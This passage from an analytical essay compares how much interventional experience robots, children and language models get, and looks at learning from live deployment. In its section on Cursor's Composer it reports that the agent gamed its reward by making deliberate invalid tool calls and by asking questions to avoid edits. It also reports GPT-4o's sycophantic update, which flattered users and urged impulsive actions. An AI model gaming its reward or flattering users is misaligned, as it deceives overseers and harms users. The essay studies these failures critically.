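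The most widely reported recent results use very little of the robot's own experience. Generalist added RL after pretraining GEN-1 and used about one hour of robot data for each task. If each decision takes five seconds, that is 720 decisions. The company reports an average success rate of 99% on tasks such as folding boxes, compared with 64% for its previous model and 19% for a model without pretraining. Generalist chose these tasks and says that its success rate on others is below 99%. Physical Intelligence reported in March 2026 that RL with a few hours of data made its robots faster at precise tasks. In both cases, the robot's own practice seems to refine abilities that came mostly from watching people.

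Developers also pass a robot's experience on to later models, as Yandex did with its software rollouts. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on earlier models' attempts, including those from the RL runs of π∗0.6, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. π0.7 matched the specialists trained with RL on laundry, espresso and box building, and did worse on all three tasks when trained without the earlier models' attempts. However, π0.7 learned from records of these attempts and did not make them itself.

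### Simulated physics

A developer can get billions of robot actions from a physics simulator, a program that calculates how objects move and collide. Suppose it runs 4,000 copies of a robot at normal speed, each receiving 50 control signals a second. In one day they would accumulate 96,000 robot-hours and 17 billion signals, nearly as much as Xiaomi's entire collection. The copies also reset instantly and don't break anything.

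Experience in a simulator also counts as interventional. Unlike a language model that writes a shop's replies, the simulator calculates its results from physical laws, so it can surprise the learner with results not predicted in any text. The learner's discoveries are still only as accurate as the calculation.

Goldberg notes that simulation works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips, but is unreliable for handling objects. A gripper touches an object at small, changing points of contact, the materials bend slightly, and friction depends on microscopic features of the surfaces. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A simulation can therefore look realistic and still train a robot to drop glasses, and more practice in that simulation would only reinforce the mistake.

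A learned world model, which predicts the results of a movement, is another substitute for physical trials. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) used feedback from a world model in RL and raised average success on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. Gains ranged from 5 percentage points on a task the robot had nearly mastered to 50 on a task with a cup. Because the tests used physical robots, they are good evidence that the predictions were useful for these tasks. The objection about circular practice still applies to anything the world model gets wrong.

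### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated robot dataset came to about one year of data, so he calculates that at the current rate it would take 100,000 years to collect as much data for a general-purpose robot as ChatGPT had. The estimate goes back to a 2024 social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence.

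The figure for text can be checked against MiMo-V2-Flash, which was pretrained on 27 trillion tokens, or about 20 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 154,000 years to read them. The amount of robot data has changed a great deal since August 2025. GEN-1's half a million hours are 57 years of data, which would reduce the gap from 100,000 times to about 1,750 times.

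In its announcement of GEN-0, Generalist went further and declared that "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company's own figures don't support this if the aim is to match text. Generalist collects 10,000 hours a week, or 59 years of data each year. At that rate it would need about 1,700 years to reach 100,000 years of data, or about 11 if it doubled its rate every year. The claim is more plausible if it means that the company can now quickly collect the data it needs. Generalist also has a commercial reason to make the claim, since it sells robot models.

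Robots may not need as much data as language models do. Xiaomi and Physical Intelligence both start from models that have already learned from text and images, so they don't have to learn what a cup is from robot data. In Xiaomi's test, 20,000 hours of gripper data (just over two years) raised success in unfamiliar rooms from 26% to 75%. But these were everyday tidying tasks that the model had practised elsewhere, and a general-purpose robot would have to do far more.

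Hours are also an odd unit for comparing text with movement. At 50 control signals a second, GEN-1's data would contain 90 billion signals, and MiMo's 27 trillion tokens are 300 times as many. Comparing the two in years makes the gap nearly six times larger. Neither ratio measures how much a model learns from an hour of reading or folding shirts.

A stricter reading of Goldberg's argument widens the gap again. He says robots need video combined with the robot's own motion commands, which a hand-held gripper doesn't record. Xiaomi and Generalist would answer that a modest amount of robot data is enough to translate what a model learned from people into commands for a particular machine, and their results support this for the tasks they tried. Goldberg is also sceptical about internet video. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but the problem of recovering exact finger movements from flat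 images is unsolved.

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and disagrees mainly about how soon. He recommends conventional engineering, with separate modules for planning and control, to make robots reliable enough to sell. They would then collect data as they work, as Ambi's sorting machines do. According to the news article *Robots are not ready to steal our jobs*, researchers from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich have debated whether robots need more data or better engineering.

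Goldberg's plan is meant to produce more data, but it would also have robots, rather than people, choose the actions. Every hour a robot works this way adds interventional experience, while an hour with a hand-held gripper adds none because a person controls the movement. His other example is Waymo, whose robot taxis drive in several American cities and call on remote operators when they encounter something unfamiliar. When a taxi edges into traffic, it can observe whether the other driver gives way. Agentic training for language models includes almost no such interaction with real people pursuing their own goals.

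## How much do children learn by experimenting?

By the age of five, a child has made between 2 million and 30 million choices whose results it could see, fewer than the central estimate of 77 million actions for Xiaomi's software agent. Yet five-year-olds know a great deal about what actions do, so the number of actions probably isn't what limits language models. Children act on a much wider range of things, and they choose some of their actions to find something out.

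### Counting a child's actions

A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has about 22,000 waking hours by its fifth birthday. Twelve hours is probably too high for babies. *Couple Relationship Quality and the Infant Home Language Environment*, a study that fitted small recorders into infants' vests, had an average of 9.12 hours of recording a day after removing naps. Five years at that rate would be about 16,700 hours.

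*Infant exuberant object play at home* (Herzberg, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) has the best figures on how much infants handle objects. It is based on videos of 40 infants aged 13 to 23 months, each filmed at home during two 2-hour visits. The infants had 10,015 bouts of object play, or about 63 an hour each. Half lasted less than 9.8 seconds. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that the infants spent 60% of their time with objects, so the average bout must have lasted about 34 seconds. A few long bouts therefore account for much of the play, and each contains many actions.

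Walking adds many more. For *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012) filmed children aged 12 to 19 months playing freely, who averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. The Association for Psychological Science's *Mini marathons* gives a daily total of 14,208 steps and 102 falls, which is six hours at that rate. According to HuffPost UK, this assumes that toddlers are active for half their waking time.

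Children also act on people by speaking to them. The recorders in the vests count a conversational turn when a child makes a sound within five seconds of an adult speaking. The count doesn't show what the child's reply led to. The table uses a guess of 40 turns an hour.

| What counts as one action | Rate | Total by age five |
|---|---|---|
| A bout of handling an object | 63 an hour | 1.4 million |
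| A speaking turn | 40 an hour | 0.9 million |
| A decision every five seconds while handling objects | 720 an hour for 60% of waking time | 9.5 million |
| A step | 14,208 a day from the first birthday | 21 million |
| A motor signal, at a robot's rate | 50 a second | 4 billion |

Counting bouts and speaking turns gives 2.3 million actions. Counting five-second decisions instead of bouts, and adding steps, gives 31 million. The rates come from the second year of life, when children handle things constantly, so they are too high for a newborn and may be wrong for a four-year-old. Counting motor signals would put the child far ahead of the software agent, but, as with robots, few of those signals are separate choices.

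The central estimate for the software agent is 2.5 to 33 times the child's total. This gap is modest given how rough both figures are, and the lowest estimate for the agent, 7.7 million, falls inside the child's range. The gap in language exposure is far wider. HuffPost UK, citing Karen Adolph, who led the walking study, reports that middle-class infants hear 2,150 words an hour. At that rate, a child would hear 47 million words by age five, or about 63 million tokens. MiMo-V2-Flash was pretrained on about 430,000 times as many.

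A child's actions also produce clearer feedback. A toddler who falls learns at once that the last step went wrong, whereas agentic RL usually gives every step of a rollout the same credit. Children also act on more varied things. The infants in Herzberg's study moved between dozens of objects an hour and spent as much time with boxes, pillows, remote controls and cabinet doors as with toys. A home may contain only a few hundred objects, compared with the 94,044 repositories in Microsoft AI's training, but a child's actions can make those objects roll, spill, tear or stick, or draw a reaction from a parent. Nearly every action in a repository changes or displays text.

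### Play that separates causes

Suppose a box has two levers, and two toys pop up when an adult presses both levers at once. Someone who only watches can't tell which lever controls which toy. The evidence is confounded, as it was in the drug records, where patients' sex and choice of treatment were correlated. A child can find out which lever controls which toy by pressing one at a time.

Schulz and Bonawitz (2007), in *Serious fun*, tested whether preschoolers distinguish confounded evidence from clear evidence. The children, who averaged 57 months old, saw a toy work in a way that either left the cause ambiguous or made it clear. The researchers took the toy away, then brought it back with a new one and let the children play for a minute. Children who had seen clear evidence played mostly with the new toy. Children who had seen confounded evidence spent more time with the old one and separated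 its possible causes as they played.

This shows that ambiguity attracts children, but pressing one lever at a time is also a natural way to play, so some of them may have separated the causes by accident. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, cite a 2011 experiment by Claire Cook, Noah Goodman and Laura Schulz. Preschoolers adjusted their exploration both to how probable each cause was and to whether the toy let them tell the causes apart, which they wouldn't have done if they were separating the causes only by accident.

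The most widely used test of this ability is the blicket detector, a machine that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. The psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced it in 2000. Under a disjunctive rule, any one blicket is enough to light the machine, while a conjunctive rule requires two together. Kosoy, Liu and colleagues built an on-screen version for *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) and let 85 children aged four and five test it as they liked.

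The children first watched a video of two machines. Some saw clear evidence that one machine followed a disjunctive rule and the other a conjunctive one, while the rest saw ambiguous demonstrations. Every child then got a new machine with three new blocks and tried to work out what made it go.

In every group, the children took less than 24 seconds on average to make the machine light up, but they went on testing for about three minutes and ran about 12 tests. An ideal learner that considered only the 11 possible combinations of rule and blickets would need 3.55 tests on average. The children ran more tests because they considered more possibilities. About two thirds of them put the same blocks on in a different order, and many repeated a combination, as if the machine might behave randomly. These are sensible checks on an unfamiliar machine, although neither order nor chance affected this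 one.

Of the children who had seen both rules at work, 71% ran enough tests to determine which blocks were blickets, compared with 32% of the others. Children in every group were more likely to call a block a blicket if it was one, but they still made many mistakes.

### Rewards and experiments

Kosoy and colleagues point out that an agent trained on this machine and rewarded for making the light go on would learn to put all the blocks on every time. This always works, so the agent would not need to find out which blocks matter. Most agentic RL similarly scores a rollout by whether the task succeeded.

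*Look Before You Leap* (2026) provides some evidence that training on tasks makes models explore less. Researchers placed language models in three environments without a task, gave them 100 steps and measured what share of a set of checkpoints they discovered. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights reached 28.5% of the checkpoints on average before it was trained on tasks with GRPO, and 18.8% afterward. The model is small, but one would expect this drop if practice at tasks teaches a model to head straight for the goal.

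Developers could reward exploration directly, but choosing the right reward is difficult. An agent paid for finding surprises may sit in front of a television showing static, because the pattern never becomes predictable. This resembles the random product codes that waste updates when a model trains to predict observations. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, propose an alternative called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's choice of action determines what happens next:

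E(s) = max over p(a) of I(S′; A | s)

Here s is the current state, A the action, S′ the next state and I the information that A and S′ give about each other. The maximum is over p(a), the probabilities with which the agent chooses each available action. Two buttons that each light a different lamp give an agent one bit of empowerment. If the lamps flicker at random whatever the agent presses, the buttons give none, so an agent that seeks empowerment isn't drawn to random noise.

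In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) compared this idea with how people explore. Children and adults played Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools, for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal. Those who achieved more also scored higher on empowerment and reached a wider variety of situations. Information gain did not track achievement, perhaps because a player can gain information by trying useless actions everywhere.

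The researchers also trained RL agents, which were built for the game and were not language models, for a million steps on the same game. Adults did better on every measure of exploration than the two kinds of agent that had only a curiosity reward. An adult pressing five keys a second could take only 6,000 actions in 20 minutes, so the adults did better with less than a hundredth of the practice. However, adults already know what a pickaxe is for, and children did worse than adults on most measures. One kind of curiosity-driven agent also beat the children on empowerment.

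*Is this machine playing?* (2026) suggests giving agents a phase of play in an open world before they start work, like a childhood. In its experiments, some language models were more inclined to play than others, so training might strengthen this inclination, though developers would still have to build the open world.

### Children and language models on the same puzzles

Early comparisons favoured children. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) gave psychologists' standard tests to LaMDA, a Google language model, and found its weakest results in causal reasoning, including blicket tasks. The study suggested that some causal learning may need exploration that the learner initiates, not just language. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 result in which language-model agents reliably discovered disjunctive rules but failed on conjunctive ones. Adults have the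 same bias, while young children are more open to either kind of rule.

More recent models do much better. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave adults and six models a detector with four objects, two of which mattered. Each participant chose its own tests, then named the objects and the rule. There are 16 possible sets of objects and two rules, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time. The table shows how often each got everything right:

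| | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

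GPT-5 beat the average adult on both rules. It also needed about as many tests as adults did, with 10.4 in its successful conjunctive trials against 11.2 for adults. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models trail the best people on conjunctive rules, but they define the best people as those who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. The evidence for GPT-5 is weaker than 24 different puzzles per rule would provide, because its 24 trials repeat six puzzles four times each. No children took part in this experiment either.

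Qin and colleagues made the most recent comparison with children, using a deliberately misleading puzzle. One hundred children aged seven to ten had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. A teacher in a video told them to match colours, which worked only for the first box. The number on the key actually had to match the number of shapes on the box, and children had to pick up a box to see all its shapes.

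Of the children, 66% opened every box, but only 15% then chose the right keys for new boxes. At least half of the children therefore completed the task without learning the rule behind it. A pass-or-fail score would have rewarded them anyway, so a high success rate in agentic training may not show that a model has learned the rules behind its tasks.

The researchers then gave language models a text version of the puzzle. The models wrote their hypotheses as short pieces of Python code, and a separate program kept track of these and chose which key to try. GPT-5.2 could complete the puzzle while holding one hypothesis at a time, and it found the number rule in some runs. DeepSeek V3.2 never found the rule, even with full descriptions of the boxes. Like the children, the models sometimes opened all the boxes using several separate guesses.

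The models always began with the colour rule they had been taught, while 21 of the 100 children tried something else first. The models' guesses stayed close to obvious features like colour, shape and number, which kept them efficient but would be a handicap if the rules were stranger. The original puzzle was already public, so the models could have read about it in pretraining, but their early mistakes suggest that they weren't simply recalling the answer. The surrounding program chose the keys, so the experiment tests how well the models generate hypotheses rather than how well they explore by themselves.

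These results weaken the claim that a model trained mostly on text can't experiment. GPT-5 can plan informative tests in a small, clearly described world. But it was told that there was a machine to figure out, which actions it could take, and when to answer. The preschoolers in the free-play study went back to the confusing toy without any such instructions.

### Is acting necessary?

Acting seems to matter most for physical skill. In *Active Motor Training Has Long-term Effects on Infants’ Object Exploration*, parents gave infants mittens and toys for sessions of 10 to 12 minutes. Some infants moved the toys themselves, and others watched a parent move them. Both groups sat in similar positions, saw the same toys and had a parent's attention, so the main difference was who moved the toys. The active training had lasting effects on how the infants explored objects.

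For causal knowledge, the best evidence comes from the adults in Samiei and colleagues' study. The researchers paired each adult who chose tests with one who only watched those tests and their results. A third group proposed tests of their own but saw a partner's results instead. Under the conjunctive rule, the groups did as follows:

| | Chose tests | Watched a partner's tests | Proposed tests, saw a partner's results |
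|---|---|---|---|
| Named the right objects | 69% | 45% | 12% |
| Named the right rule | 82% | 69% | 57% |

The watchers had the same evidence as their partners, so an ideal reasoner would have done equally well in either position. Samiei and colleagues think that people who act do better because they can test the possibility they are considering. A watcher who suspects the third object has to hope that their partner tries it. The third group's very poor performance may reflect confusion more than the effect of acting, since the results didn't match the tests they had proposed.

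Unlike a person, a training program can go over the same record many times, so a model might lose less by only watching. Samiei and colleagues report that models did not consistently gain from choosing their own tests. Acting helped people considerably here, but nearly half of the adults who only watched still named the right objects, compared with the 6% expected from blind guessing.

People also learn a great deal from being told. Yiu and colleagues use the example of the moon, which we know causes the tides even though nobody can move it to check. Most children believe adults who say that falling off a roof would hurt them, without testing it. Someone who has never been able to lift a hammer because of a severe motor impairment can still know what a hammer does to a nail. But that person can still choose where to look, ask questions and ask others to do things, and these are all actions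 with consequences.

Watching and acting may work best together. The children who saw both rules at work in the blicket video were more than twice as likely to run enough tests afterwards. They learned from the video which kinds of machine were possible, and from their own tests which kind they had. Language models also observe before they act, since pretraining comes before agentic RL.

### What evolution supplies

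A child's few million actions may be a misleading standard because natural selection has already shaped human brains and senses. A baby may therefore need only a little experience to learn the rest. Yiu and colleagues mention studies suggesting that very young infants already perceive one object pushing another as cause and effect. On this view, an artificial learner without this inheritance would need far more actions than a child.

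RL agents that start from nothing need more experience than children. In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of agent on a simplified blicket detector for up to 3 million steps, compared with a child's 12 tests. The agents learned the versions they trained on but did poorly on new ones. The researchers caution that the handful of versions may have been too few to learn a general rule from.

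Pretraining gives language models prior knowledge too, and by one crude measure far more than the genome gives children. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying at most 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits. Ord's figures imply around 44 trillion bits for the pretraining of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, about 7,000 times as many. Both numbers are loose upper limits, but they make it hard to argue that language models need more experience than children because they start with less prior knowledge.

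Evolution and pretraining provide different kinds of inheritance, however. Natural selection kept the bodies and brains whose actions worked, so inherited traits reflect the consequences of actions even without any individual learning from them. Pretraining fits a model to what people wrote. Yiu and colleagues argue that language models succeed at causal questions because they detect patterns in text by people who had causal models, and that a system could link the words "fire" and "smoke" without representing that one causes the other. GPT-5's results on the detector are hard to explain by such links alone. But a model trained on text by adults may also pick up their habits, including their reluctance to consider conjunctive rules.

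Innate knowledge can't be the whole explanation for children either. Yiu and colleagues point out that children learn how television remotes and smartphones work, which evolution can't have prepared anyone for. Children have to learn this by pressing the buttons, or by watching and asking somebody who has. A toddler who presses a button or drops a cup tests a belief about that same kind of object, whereas a model that runs a command can correct what it read about software but doesn't test what it read about cups and people.

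## Does use after release add to the experience?

After release, a language model interacts with real people who have their own aims and projects, which it rarely does in training. It could also take as many actions within days or weeks as in a training run. But developers seldom change a released model's weights while people are using it, and the model they later train on the logs is often a different one. Cursor, the code-editor company, is an exception, and its two experiments with training on live users are the best evidence of what a model can learn from this kind of experience.

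### From a session to changed weights

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to make a search page load faster. The agent edits a database query and runs the tests, which pass. The programmer keeps the edit, but an hour later rewrites half of it because the page now shows old results.

The agent chose the edit, and the programmer and their computer determined what followed. The agent saw the test output in time to use it. It didn't see the rewrite, which happened after the session, although the editor could record it. An update can change the weights only after the company stores a log and a program turns it into a training signal, such as a lower score for an edit that didn't last. Without that update, the model is just as likely to make the same edit for the next customer.

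Session logs from a released model are better evidence about the effects of actions than most human records. Like a training rollout, a session log can include everything the model read before it acted, so only chance explains why it made one edit rather than another in the same context. A company loses this advantage if it stores only part of the context or trains only on conversations that users chose to rate.

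The data are on-policy as long as the model in training is the one that acted. After one update, the model would act slightly differently, so the log no longer matches its behaviour exactly. Developers tolerate a small lag, which Microsoft AI limits to 40 updates. A successor trained on the log months later learns from another model's choices, even if both models have the same product name.

| Test | Nobody trains on the log | The same model trains within hours | A later model trains on the log |
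|---|---|---|---|
| The learner chose the action | Yes | Yes, or nearly | No |
| Something outside it determined the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The learner sees the response | During the session | During the session and through the training signal | Only through the log and the training signal |
| The weights change | No | Yes | Yes |

### Tab and the value of silence

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and sometimes displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that it handles over 400 million requests a day.

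Jain illustrates the reward with a model that should show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance, p, is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of +0.15, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so the model does better by not making the second suggestion. The reward Cursor actually uses also accounts for a suggestion's size and possible jumps to other places in the code.

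Each update's calculation is valid only for suggestions sampled from the model being updated, so Cursor releases each new version to users before calculating the next update. Releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, that is 25 to 33 million requests per update.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer. So the model mainly learned when to show nothing, which is useful to a programmer but isn't evidence that its suggestions improved.

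Tab's training passes all four tests, though each response it learns from is little more than a keypress. Even if only one request in a hundred led to a visible suggestion, users would judge 4 million suggestions a day, compared with the 5.3 million attempts DeepSeek-R1-Zero made in its whole training run. But these are all examples of one kind of action, like the packages that Ambi's robots sort. An acceptance also shows only that the programmer wanted the edit, not whether the program worked afterwards.

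### A new Composer every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its agent, Composer, on live use. Composer works through a request in many steps, and its users judge the result. In each training cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version and converts users' reactions into rewards. Cursor then updates the weights, tests the new version on its own benchmarks and releases it.

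| | Tab | Composer |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Over 400 million requests a day | Billions of tokens per cycle |
| Time between updates | 1.5 to 2 hours | About 5 hours |
| Signal | Whether the user accepts a suggestion | Users' reactions, and the edits the model makes |
| Measured gain | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher acceptance rate | 2.28% more edits that persist, 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, 10.3% less delay |

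The Composer gains come from A/B tests on Composer 1.5, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. The gains are small, but they are credible if chance decides who gets which version, because the tests then have the same design as the drug trial with a coin flip.

One reason may be that live use gives a noisy training signal. A user's project doesn't reset, so Composer gets one attempt at each request and has no group of rollouts to compare it with. A user may also be satisfied only because the request was easy. This noise averages out only over many sessions, and Jackson and colleagues report needing large batches to see progress.

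They accept the noise because the user is the part of the environment that is hardest to simulate.

Composer also learned to exploit the way Cursor turned sessions into rewards. Cursor at first discarded sessions that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make one on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid the bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. This would have drastically reduced the number of edits, so Cursor changed the reward. In both cases the model had learned a real consequence of its actions, but that consequence was in Cursor's scoring system and didn't help the user.

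Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score and no user complains. This is reasonable, but their example only partly supports it, because Cursor found the drop in editing by monitoring the model's behaviour. A company that monitored its model less closely might have taken longer to notice.

### How many actions could use supply?

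Cursor's "billions of tokens" can be converted into a rough number of actions. Suppose a cycle collects 5 billion tokens and a step takes 1,250, as in the estimate for Xiaomi's software agent. Then:

- 5 billion ÷ 1,250 = 4 million actions per cycle
- 24 hours ÷ 5 hours = 4.8 cycles a day
- 4 million × 4.8 = 19.2 million actions a day

At that rate, Composer would reach the central estimate of 77 million actions for Xiaomi's agent in four days, and the 2.5 billion actions estimated from Composer 1.5's computing power in about four months. With 2 billion tokens per cycle, reaching 77 million would take ten days.

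The true rate could be much lower, because Cursor may count the context that an agent rereads at every step. In the central case, each step would then count as about 25,600 tokens, so 5 billion tokens would contain 195,000 actions. At that rate, Composer would need 82 days to reach 77 million actions.

Training can also grow faster than use, because a company can rent machines more quickly than it can gain customers. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining followed by large-scale RL. According to the newsletter machinelearningatscale, the rollouts ran on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines, which are isolated computers simulated in software. If 200,000 of them ran at once and each finished a 40-step rollout every half hour, they would carry out 384 million actions a day, 20 times the higher estimate for live use. This is an estimate of the machines'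 capacity, and the actual number may have been lower because the chips that run the model may not have kept up.

Chatbots have far more users than coding agents. OpenAI reported in 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. One reply to each would be 500 million actions a week, more than six times the estimate for Xiaomi's agent. Most of those replies are conversation, so their consequences are what people do or feel next, and ChatGPT observes very little of that.

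### When users rewarded the wrong thing

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows what can go wrong when a developer trains on the part it does observe. The company began releasing the update on 24 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

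OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem partly to a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. If approval makes up 10% of the total, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.62. At 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65.

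The feedback was probably also indirect. In the RL that OpenAI describes, the reward signals score new responses that no user has seen, so a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings must have estimated what users would think of them. By the four tests, this is closer to practising with a simulated user than to learning from a real one, even though the estimate was based on real people's ratings.

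OpenAI tested the update on real users in an A/B test before release, and they seemed to like it. This experiment was also misleading, because it measured the update's effect on immediate approval, while OpenAI needed to know its effect on people's lives. As with Silver and Sutton's cake recipe, people gave their approval before they saw the consequences. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because the users' signals were positive.

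OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of an update that also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the feedback buttons may not have been the main cause of the sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

### Waiting for the consequences

Long-term effects are hard to use because the data go stale while the developer waits. Composer currently gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. If Cursor waited 30 days to see whether the edit caused problems, a model updated every five hours would have gone through 144 updates. Microsoft AI's limit of 40 updates would allow a wait of only about eight days. A developer could update the model less often, but it would then learn more slowly from everything else.

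Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. They think feedback will be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. It would still miss a design that causes problems a year later, or advice that a person follows and regrets without telling the chatbot.

### Which logs can developers use?

Privacy terms remove a large part of use from training, and they remove it unevenly. Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok all train on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out. The developers' own pages describe the limits:

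| Product | Logs the developer may train on | Logs it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | Personal accounts, by default | Personal accounts that opt out; business and API use, by default |
| Claude, including Claude Code | Personal accounts that allow it | Personal accounts that decline; commercial and API use |
| Gemini app | Personal accounts, by default | Accounts that opt out |
| GitHub Copilot | Free, Pro and Pro+ accounts, by default | Accounts that opt out; Business and Enterprise |
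| Cursor | Accounts with Privacy Mode off | Accounts with Privacy Mode on |

Companies keep changing their terms for using these logs. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that Copilot, its coding assistant, would start using them on 24 April 2026. GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees and reported that users accepted more suggestions in several programming languages. According to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, Anthropic keeps data for up to five years if users allow training and for 30 days if they don't. In November 2026, Google announced in *We're updating controls in the Gemini app* that people would be able to opt out of training without giving up their chat history, so more of them may opt out.

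Excluding business accounts probably removes much of the most valuable experience. When an agent handles a company's invoices or repairs its main product, its actions affect many people, but by default OpenAI and Anthropic can't train on those sessions. The remaining data come mostly from individuals. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI says it may train on a whole conversation if a user who has opted out rates a reply in it. The usable data from these users therefore include only conversations in which they rated a reply.

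A log is also less useful than the environment it came from. The log of the search-page session contains the result of one edit, whereas a copy of the project would let a later model try several. OpenAI has a separate setting for whether it may train on full Codex environments, which suggests that it recognizes the difference. Cursor may store codebase data as well as prompts when Privacy Mode is off, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

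The sessions most useful for training can also be the most sensitive. Daybreak Blue gives security specialists access to an OpenAI model for defensive work, such as finding flaws in software, and their sessions can contain flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to train on these sessions in personal accounts from 29 November 2026, even if the user had switched training off. After an immediate backlash, OpenAI promised a separate way to opt out.

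### Learning on the job

Researchers are looking for ways to use the rest of what users reveal. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a deployed model's experience is usually thrown away, that the developer normally can't access the user's environment, and that feedback arrives as text without a score. Its method extracts knowledge from a deployed model's rollouts and consolidates it into the model. The updated model is then redeployed and collects better rollouts. This partly answers Sutton's complaint that nothing in a language model changes after a surprise, although the model changes only between rounds of use.

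*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message as the training signal. Suppose a model gives a recipe in grams and the user replies that she only has measuring cups. The method gives the same model that reply and calculates how it would have answered the original request with that information. Training then moves the model's original answer towards that one. The reply provides far more information than a thumbs-down because it also explains what was wrong.

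Training on WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, with this method improved how well models followed instructions. ChatGPT wrote the replies, so any other model trained on them learns from another agent's actions. The method can also teach only what users ask for. A user who wants flattery will ask for more of it, and a model trained on hindsight could learn to offer it sooner.

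*CARE* (2026) goes further by deploying each new version to customers. Its agent handles complaints for a food-delivery platform in seven regions, including Brazil, Hong Kong and Saudi Arabia. In each of five rounds, the next version learns from repairs of failures found in live conversations. The customer in the log never saw the repaired reply, so nobody knows how that customer would have reacted. But the next version serves new customers, and some of their orders actually arrive late or cold, which never happens on a copied delivery website.

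The platform splits its traffic between CARE's model and GPT-5.4, the model it replaces. Both serve customers over the same period, which is fairer than comparing one month with the next. The main measure is the share of customer ratings that are four or five stars. These ratings have the same weakness as the thumbs-up button, since a customer may give five stars for a refund that the platform shouldn't have paid.

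Frequent updates can cause a model to lose old skills as it learns new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) studies when a small model learns from user feedback during use and when it gets worse. It cites a theory of human memory in which the hippocampus records new events quickly and the neocortex absorbs them slowly, so that a single experience doesn't disrupt what a person already knows.

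Memory kept outside the weights works a little like that quick store. The system saves notes about a user or project and puts them back into the model's context in later sessions. In the search-page example, a note that the programmer needs current results could keep the agent from repeating its mistake. Silver and Sutton would count this as adaptation, though Sutton on his own would not. The lesson is quick to add and easy to delete, but it stays with one user unless a developer trains it into the weights. Notes can also make a bad habit worse. OpenAI found that user memory sometimes increased GPT-4o's sycophancy, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

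## How much experience would be enough?

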